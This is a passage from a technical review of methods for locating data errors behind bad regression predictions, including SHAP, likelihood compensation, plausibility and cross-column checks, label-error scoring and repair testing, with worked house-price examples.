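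The near-zero SHAP values for the reactor's true signals also depend on the setup. Dahm and colleagues filled in unknown signals with their readings from the start of the 30 seconds, whereas standard SHAP would have used typical readings from the reactor's whole history. The true signals stayed almost constant during those 30 seconds, so they contributed little. If operators had been moving the control rods when the attack began, the true signals might have had large SHAP values too.

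True data can also produce negative SHAP values, because in a real shutdown the signals agree with the true neutron count and can reduce the error in the same way. SHAP can show which signals agree with the recorded count, but the operators need other evidence that the count is false. Dahm and colleagues also report SHAP values averaged over many shutdowns, and do not give the share of individual attacks in which SHAP would have identified the right signals.

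They found some of that other evidence with rules that they wrote by hand. For example, a rod's recorded position should not change by more than 0.7 centimetres when its motion indicator says that it is still. The table shows how many of the suspicious moments broke each rule:

| False signals | Rod position against rod movement | Neutron count against its rate of change | Rate of change against rod movement |
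|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron count only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Count and rate of change | 0% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Count, rate of change and rod positions | 94.0% | 0% | 24.5% |

Real emergency shutdowns and rapid power changes broke none of the rules. The rules work because they compare signals that must agree under the laws of physics, but writing them takes detailed knowledge of the reactor. A broken rule also identifies two signals that disagree but doesn't show which one is false.

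### The missing tests on tabular regression

Very few studies seem to plant wrong values in a table, train a regression model and check whether SHAP ranks the affected feature first. Mougan and Nielsen (2022) come close in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, which applies SHAP to a model's estimated uncertainty on tabular regression data. In a later version, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, the experiment on finding the source of a problem shifts the test data by five standard deviations. For floor area in the house file, that would be an error of 150 square metres, far larger than most mistakes. The experiment also doesn't report how often SHAP identifies the right feature.

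Mougan and Nielsen did not rely on such shifts to test whether their method detects a loss of accuracy. If a feature changed like this in the real world, the target might change too, so keeping the old targets would be unrealistic. They instead sorted each dataset by one feature, trained the model on the middle third and tested it on all three parts. Their objection is sound for real changes but doesn't apply to data errors. Typing the wrong floor area doesn't change what a house sold for, so altering the feature and keeping the target is the right test for such errors.

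*Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI* (2024) studies real prediction errors in regression instead of planted ones. Its random forests estimate soil properties from features calculated from images that record 150 or more bands of light. The researchers compared SHAP values for large overestimates, large underestimates and the best predictions. The same features appeared in all three groups, but in different orders, so it was hard to tell which features had caused the errors. Lucic and colleagues found much the same with LIME in the supermarket data.

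Anomaly detection researchers plant wrong values more often, but they explain anomaly scores instead of regression errors. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) replaces one value in a table of cars with the largest in its column. Each feature has a reconstruction error, which is the gap between its recorded value and the one expected from the usual patterns. In one example, the false value was a car's weight, but engine size had the largest error. The paper then tests whether Shapley values rank the altered feature higher than the plain errors do.

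*A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) adds noise to one or three randomly chosen features and scores each explanation method by how highly it ranks them. For a single altered feature, the score is the average of 1/rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as ½. This design would work equally well for regression errors. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) replaces a feature with noise that should not explain the anomaly. SHAP included this feature in its explanations less often than LIME did. But even a good anomaly score can lead to the wrong feature. In two-sensor tests by Blum and colleagues, a large fault in one sensor made the Shapley test flag the healthy one.

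The house model gives an idea of what a proper test on regression would find. Suppose area and rooms are independent and follow bell curves with the standard deviations used earlier, 30 square metres and 1.5 rooms. The model predicts every correctly recorded house perfectly. Now plant an error that raises the prediction by 30, either by adding 15 square metres or by adding 3 rooms. The table shows how often the altered feature would have the larger SHAP value, ignoring signs:

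| Altered feature | Ranked first before the error | Ranked first after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 84% | 86% |
| Rooms | 16% | 38% |

If the errors were split evenly between the two features, SHAP would rank the right one first 62% of the time, while always checking area would be right 50% of the time. If four-fifths of the errors were in area, SHAP would be right about 76% of the time and always checking area would be right 80%. A test that reported only SHAP's success rate could therefore make it look useful even when always checking area would do better.

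Larger errors are easier to find, although a range check would often catch them too. Smaller errors become easier to find when they affect many rows and there is a clean period to compare against. If a new form makes every room count 3 too high, the average SHAP value of rooms rises from 0 to 30, while the average for area stays at 0. Chance differences in floor area would still rank area first in about one in eight batches of ten houses, but almost never in batches of 100.

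Averaging SHAP values helps less when errors are scattered. If one room count in a hundred is 3 too high, the average SHAP value rises by 0.3. It would take more than 20,000 houses for that rise to reach three times its standard error, and even then the average would not show which records were wrong.

The successful experiments had similar advantages, none of which an analyst with one badly predicted house has. The advertising faults usually affected half or all of the rows, and the researchers could compare the data with the previous day's. In the census data, people looked at 1,000 rows after practising on the same fault. The researchers in the hospital study knew where and when to look for the swapped operating rooms.

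## Which methods locate data errors more directly?

When a model badly mispredicts the price of one house, an analyst can ask narrower questions than which feature moved the prediction. The analyst can ask what change to the inputs would remove the residual, whether any value looks wrong regardless of the prediction, whether the fault could be in the sale price or the training data, and how correcting a suspect value changes the residual.

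### The smallest change that explains the price

Likelihood compensation, the method by Idé and colleagues, needs a row's features x, its observed target y and a model f that the analyst can run. It does not need the training data. It looks for corrections δ, one per feature, that make this total as small as possible:

[y − f(x + δ)]² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) × Σδᵢ² + ν × Σ|δᵢ|

The first term is the squared residual after the correction, scaled by σ, the typical size of the model's errors on similar rows. The other two terms form an elastic-net penalty. The λ term discourages large corrections, and the ν term sets small ones to exactly zero. The researchers recommend rescaling the features first, so that a correction of 1 equals one standard deviation in every feature.

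Row (b) lists an area of 100 instead of 150, with 4 rooms and a price of 440, and the model predicts 340. The search starts with almost no correction. It makes 1,000 copies of the row with small random changes, runs the model on them and fits a line to the predictions to estimate each feature's slope. It then moves each feature in the direction that brings the prediction closer to 440, moving features with steeper slopes further. Next, it shrinks every correction a little and sets the smallest to zero. It repeats these steps until the corrections stop changing.

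Suppose σ is 50, and λ and ν are 0.5 and 0.1, the values the researchers used for their office building. With the standard deviations used earlier, 30 square metres and 1.5 rooms, the method raises the area by 35 square metres and the number of rooms by 0.2. The prediction rises to 412, and the penalty keeps it from reaching 440. The largest correction is to the right feature and has the right sign, but it is smaller than the true correction of 50 square metres.

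The same settings give the wrong answer for row (a), which lists 7 rooms instead of 4 and has a residual of 30. The method lowers the area by about 10 square metres and doesn't change the number of rooms. Changing the area by only half a standard deviation, or 15 square metres, would remove the residual, whereas the number of rooms would have to change by two standard deviations. But when clerks drop digits or copy values from the wrong line, the error isn't necessarily the smallest change that would explain the price.

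In a linear model, the corrections always follow the order of the slopes. One standard deviation of area changes the prediction by 60 and one of rooms by only 15, so likelihood compensation ranks area first for every house. LIME also gives every house the same ranking. The residual determines only the sign and size of the corrections. This may partly explain why Idé and Abe found such a large overlap with LIME's top features. In a nonlinear model, the slopes differ from row to row, so the ranking can too.

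Analysts can improve the method by changing the penalty, which Idé and colleagues designed to incorporate knowledge about the problem. If clerks mistype room counts far more often than areas, a lighter penalty on rooms would make the method more likely to correct room counts. Adjusting the penalty this way requires a record of past mistakes.

For the office building, the researchers calculated one set of corrections for each day from that day's 24 hourly readings. For the days around Thursday 19 October, the method highlighted the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday. Electricity use had followed a weekend pattern because of the national holiday, and the building professionals valued this clue. But the record was correct, so an analyst who took the corrections literally would have introduced an error by relabelling a Thursday as a weekend day.

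### Values that would have given a reasonable prediction

Lucic and colleagues' method, Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions, gives ranges instead of a single correction. For a row with a large error, it uses LIME to choose the five most important features. It draws random replacement values for them from the range that is normal among well-predicted rows, runs the model on each altered copy, and keeps the copies whose error is no longer large. For each feature, the analyst sees the mean of the kept values plus or minus one standard deviation, and whether sales rise or fall with that feature.

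For row (b), suppose an error above 50 counts as large and the analyst varies one feature at a time. Areas between 125 and 175 give a reasonable prediction, so the reported range is about 136 to 164, which contains the true area of 150. Only room counts between 9 and 19 would give a reasonable prediction, but the normal range ends at about 8. The method points to area because it uses other rows to determine which values are normal.

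The researchers give this example of a badly predicted store:

| Feature | Recorded value | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| Total contract hours | 9,628 | 4,140 to 6,565 |
| Advertising costs | 18,161 | 8,290 to 15,322 |
| Number of transactions | 97,332 | 51,219 to 75,600 |
| Total headcount | 226 | 95 to 153 |
| Floor surface | 2,014 | 972 to 1,725 |

All five values are high, but they are consistent with each other. The store has about 43 contract hours per employee, the same ratio as the midpoints of the two ranges. Five separate errors in the same direction would be unlikely, so this is probably a large store whose sales the model overestimated.

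In the test data, all five features were outside their ranges in 48% of the rows with large errors and in 24% of the others. Only 4% of rows had large errors, so only about one in 13 rows with all five values out of range had one. An out-of-range value is therefore weak evidence of a problem. The researchers also did not check whether any of these values were wrong.

A user study tested whether people could use the ranges. Of 75 participants from the company and the University of Amsterdam, 44 saw the explanations and 31 did not. The group with explanations judged correctly 84% of the time whether a prediction would have a large error, and 75% could say how to change the inputs to avoid one. The other group did not answer these questions, so there is no baseline for those scores. Participants who saw the explanations agreed more strongly that they understood why the model made large errors,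 but they did not trust the model more and were not more willing to use it. No participant had to find a wrong entry, which is a different task from understanding why a model's output is far off.

### Checking whether a value is plausible

Other methods check for bad values without starting from the prediction. The simplest, a range check, can reject impossible values, such as a negative area, but should only flag unusual ones for a person to review.

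Checks between columns can be much more sensitive. Suppose the file for row (b) also contains the price per square metre from the sales agreement, 2.93, and the areas of the two floors, 80 and 70. Multiplying the recorded area of 100 by 2.93 gives 293, not the price of 440. The floor areas add up to 150, not 100. Several different errors could explain either mismatch, but a single error could explain both only if it is in the recorded area.

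*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on published measurements of two crystals. Physical laws relate a crystal's electrical, optical and elastic constants, which gave the researchers 16 equations to check. They planted ten realistic errors one at a time, such as a lost decimal point or a missing minus sign. Eight of the errors broke at least one equation by more than three times its uncertainty. The two missed errors were small compared with the measurement uncertainty. In one case, the wrong constant broke all four equations that contained it and no others.

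They also built a synthetic benchmark that imitates a database compiled from research papers. It has 400 materials and about 1,300 records, 15% of them wrong, and the researchers generated it ten times. They combined several checks:

| Check | Share of errors found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equations between columns | 33% | 99.8% |
| Agreement between papers reporting the same value | 58% | 98% |
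| Prediction by a model trained on other records | 72% | 84% |
| All checks together | 81% | 85% |

The equations found 82% of the errors in records with enough columns to use them, but most records lacked those columns. Range checks never flagged a correct value, but they found only 38% of the unit errors. Together, the checks found every unit error, but only 57% of misread digits and 55% of values assigned to the wrong material, since these mistakes often produce plausible numbers.

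The combined score was also useful for deciding which records to review first. Each record's score was its worst result on any check, relative to that check's threshold. Reviewing the most suspicious 10% of records found 64% of the errors, and reviewing 15% found 83%. Reviewing records at random would have found 10% and 15%.

Manoj and colleagues warn that their percentages don't predict performance on a real database, because they chose the mix of errors and made the property fairly easy to predict. When 5% of records were wrong, just 55% of the flags were correct. But an audit of their real database gave broadly similar results. Of 112 values that had passed an automatic filter, 30 were defective, and simple checks found 21 of those. The values came from three dense technical papers, so the error rate in ordinary papers is probably lower.

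If a table's columns are related, they can be used to check one another even without known equations. *CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool that adds errors to a table and tries to find and repair them. The tool trains one model per column to predict that column from all the others. Conformal prediction, a way of calibrating a model's uncertainty, turns each prediction into a set of acceptable values. The tool flags any value outside this set and replaces it with the model's prediction.

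At a confidence level of 99.9%, the method found about 65% of planted errors and flagged about 0.7% of correct values. This false-alarm rate is six or seven times the 0.1% that the confidence level should allow, perhaps because a wrong value in one column also distorts the predictions for other columns. Even a rate this low produces many false alarms when errors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 values are wrong, the method finds about 65 of them and flags about as many correct values. A model that used the data performed 0.7% to 3.5% better after repairs, depending on how the errors were distributed.

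A flag also doesn't always fall on the wrong column. In row (b), let area and rooms be independent, and let prices scatter around the model's predictions with a standard deviation of 50. Predicting each value from the other two gives these gaps:

| Value | Recorded | Predicted from the others | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 440 | 340 | 2.0 |
| Area | 100 | 130 | 1.5 |
| Rooms | 4 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

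The correct price looks the most suspicious, and the wrong area comes second. At 99.9% confidence, the tool would flag none of them.

### Is the target or a training row wrong?

A wrong target can look like a wrong feature, so it helps to test the target directly. The obvious way is to sort rows by the size of their residuals, but Mueller, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting Errors in Numerical Data via any Regression Model* that a correct value can also have a large residual, either because the training data had few similar rows or because the outcome is hard to predict even with plenty of data.

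The method estimates both sources of uncertainty. It trains several copies of the model on random resamples of the data and measures how much their predictions differ, which shows where the model has too little data. It also trains another model to predict the size of the residuals, which shows where outcomes vary a lot. It then divides each residual by the combined uncertainty. For example, a residual of 100 on an unusual country house, where errors of 50 are normal, scores 2. A residual of 60 on a standard flat, where errors of 15 are normal, scores 4, so a reviewer should check the flat's price first.

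To estimate how many targets are wrong, the method removes increasing numbers of the most suspicious rows and retrains the model each time. Removing bad rows should improve predictions on new data, while removing good rows should make them worse. The estimate is the number of removed rows that gives the best predictions.

*Detecting Errors in a Numerical Response via Any Regression Model* (Zhou and Mueller, 2024) tests the scores on five datasets with real errors. Each dataset has two versions of the target, such as air quality measured by a cheap sensor and by a high-quality one. The detector received only the less reliable version, and the researchers used the better one to identify which values were wrong. With four types of model, the adjusted scores nearly always found errors better than plain residuals did. The paper reports that they also did better than other approaches in simulations.

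This is stronger evidence than most attribution methods have, because the errors were real and the true values were known. But the method assumes the other columns are correct. In row (b), the wrong area would give the price a suspicious score. An analyst can make area the target and run the method again, but then a wrong price can make a correct area look suspicious.

The bad prediction may also come from errors in other rows that the model learned from. Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use Shapley values to look for these, with groups of training rows as the players instead of features. The value of a set of groups S comes from a model trained only on those groups, f_S:

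v(S) = (y − f_S(x))² − y²

A group's Shapley value is the average change in squared error when the group is added to the training data. The only purpose of subtracting y² from the squared error is to make the result zero when there is no training data, since the prediction is then set to zero.

They tested this on daily bike rentals by changing the recorded number of rentals on two days in the training data. The model predicted each day's rentals by copying the number recorded for the most similar training day. For predictions on the two altered days, the group containing the errors had a positive Shapley value, meaning it increased the squared error. For 14 unaffected days, the same group reduced the squared error.

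This is about the easiest case, because the model copied the wrong numbers directly. A model that averages many rows dilutes an error, and the bad group can look helpful. Suppose a model predicts the price of a house worth 450 from two equally large groups of sales of identical houses. Group A records the correct price of 450, and group B wrongly records 540. The model predicts the average price in its training data, or 340 if it has none. The squared errors are 12,100 with no data, 0 with A, 8,100 with B, and 2,025 with both. The Shapley values for squared error are about −9,088 for A and −988 for B. Group B's value is negative because its wrong prices still give a better prediction than no data. The analyst should therefore look for the group that reduces the error least, rather than require a positive value.

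The method identifies a group rather than a single row or column, and it requires a lot of retraining. Seven groups have 128 possible combinations, which is manageable for a small model, but treating each day of a year as its own group would make an exact calculation impossible.

A newer kind of model avoids the retraining. A tabular foundation model is a neural network, trained in advance on many tables, that reads a set of labelled rows and predicts new ones without changing its own parameters. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, estimate how much each labelled row influences such a model. They take the network's internal representation of every row and fit a simple linear model to it. Each row then gets this score:

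score = leverage × (residual of the linear model)²

Leverage measures how strongly a row pulls the fitted model towards itself. Rows with high scores have labels that the other rows don't support.

The researchers corrupted 20% of the labels in 38 datasets. A randomly chosen wrong label had a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one 88% of the time with one foundation model and 89% with another. Calculating the scores took less than three seconds on average, while rerunning the model without each row in turn took at least a hundred times as long. The scores also helped models that weren't used to calculate them. Removing the 20% of rows that looked most harmful on validation data raised one such model's accuracy, averaged over classes, from 59% to 65%, while removing 20% at random lowered it slightly.

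All 38 datasets were classification problems, and the researchers leave regression to future work. The formula would make sense for a numerical target, but regression adds the difficulty Mueller and colleagues describe. A correct price can have a large residual because prices vary a lot for that kind of house.

### Repairing a value and running the model again

The most direct way to test a suspect value is to replace it and run the model again. If the replacement is the true value, the test measures the error effect.

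A smaller residual doesn't prove that the repair is right, however. In row (b), 14 rooms would remove the residual just as completely as the correct area. The replacement therefore has to come from somewhere other than the price. The best source is the original document. If there isn't one, the analyst can predict the feature from the other features, leaving out the target. With a correlation of 0.8 between area and rooms, this gives:

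| Suspect value | Replacement | New prediction | Estimated error effect | True error effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row (a), rooms 7 | 6 | 460 | 500 | 900 |
| Row (a), area 150 | 148 | 466 | 224 | 0 |
| Row (b), area 100 | 100 | 340 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Row (b), rooms 4 | 4 | 340 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates rank the features correctly in row (a), although they also attribute some of the error to the area, which is correct. They fail in row (b), where the recorded area is wrong but fits the number of rooms perfectly. An estimated error effect can therefore help decide which values to check, but it can't replace checking them.

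Some repairs are safer because the mistake leaves a clear pattern. Manoj and colleagues searched their benchmark for values that differed from other reports of the same quantity by almost exactly a power of ten, such as 10 or 100. Moving the decimal point brought 92% of these values close to the true value. The rest had other errors that happened to look similar, so the team stores each repair as a proposal and keeps the original value.

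Repairing a whole table is harder to evaluate, because cleaning can change the test data as well as the training data. Nevin, Lees and Groth (2025), in *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines*, studied this with regression models that predicted the prices of Airbnb rentals and, from census data, people's ages. For the rentals, they combined ways of handling missing values, outliers and duplicates into 98 cleaning procedures. They trained three types of model on each cleaned version of the training data and tested every model on each cleaned version of the test data, using 20 random splits.

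How the test data was cleaned often mattered more than how the training data was cleaned. Gradient-boosting models scored worse on every test set whose missing values had been filled in than on any test set whose incomplete rows had been deleted. Deletion removed rows from the test, including any that an analyst was trying to fix, so the better scores don't show that it repaired anything. Some procedures also changed the distribution of recorded prices, and Nevin and colleagues suggest that the new distribution may have been easier to model.

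They also found that cleaning the training and test data the same way was usually not best. With random forests, a different training procedure scored higher than the matching one for 93 of the 98 test procedures. A high count would be expected even if all 98 training procedures were equally good, because the matching one would then come first only about once in 98 times. But only six training procedures ever scored highest, which suggests that some really were better. For gradient boosting, the differences were not statistically significant.

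To measure a repair fairly, an analyst should therefore compare predictions using the same rows, model and targets, and change only the suspect value. To test a repair in the training data, the analyst has to retrain the model but should keep the test data unchanged. Wrong targets in the test data can also hide a real improvement. In the benchmark by Manoj and colleagues, cleaning the training data reduced the average error by 22% when they measured it against the true values, but by only 16% against uncleaned test data.

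### A procedure for one bad prediction

The methods work best when cheap checks come first and attributions only decide the order of the remaining work:

1. Check the target against its source, and compare the residual with the model's usual error on similar rows. A large residual may be normal for an unusual house.
2. Check units, ranges, placeholders for missing values and any equations between columns. If many rows went wrong at once, look at the pipeline's records and at loss attributions over time.
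3. Predict each feature from the other features, without using the target, and note any large gaps.
4. Put the features in order. Start with those that failed a check, then take the rest by the size of their marginal SHAP values. A feature with a SHAP value of zero stays on the list unless the model ignores it, since a wrong value can happen to be average.
5. Compare each value with its original source. If it is wrong, correct it and run the model again to measure the error effect. Don't change a value just because doing so reduces the residual.
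6. If every value is correct, leave the row alone. Look for wrong training rows, or for something the model doesn't know about, such as a public holiday.

### Testing the order with planted errors

Step 4 uses SHAP, but another ranking method may work better on a particular dataset. An analyst can test this by planting errors in rows that someone has checked against their sources and that the model didn't train on. The analyst changes one feature value in one row, leaves the target unchanged, and records where each method ranks the altered feature. Recording the error effect as well shows whether a method finds the errors with large effects.

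The planted errors should resemble real ones. The software behind the tool by Chandler and colleagues separates the type of error, such as a wrong unit, from the rows it affects. Errors can occur at random, depend on another column, or depend on the value itself. For example, clerks might drop a digit more often when the number is long.

The comparison should include a simple outlier score, which is a value's distance from its mean in standard deviations. It doesn't use the model at all, so an attribution method that can't beat it adds nothing to the search. The earlier test on the house model planted errors that raised the prediction by 30, either 15 extra square metres or 3 extra rooms. The table shows how often each method would rank the altered feature first:

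| Method | Errors in area | Errors in rooms | Errors split evenly | Four-fifths of errors in area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value, ignoring signs | 86% | 38% | 62% | 76% |
| Simple outlier score | 54% | 86% | 70% | 60% |
| Likelihood compensation | 100% | 0% | 50% | 80% |

Likelihood compensation scores the same as always checking area, because in this model it always picks area. The outlier score does best when errors are split evenly, since three extra rooms are much more unusual than 15 extra square metres. SHAP does best only when between about 60% and 73% of the errors are in area.

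The right choice therefore depends on where errors usually occur, which an analyst can estimate from past corrections. For the test, 400 planted errors per feature are enough to detect differences as large as most of those in the table, because each success rate then has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points.
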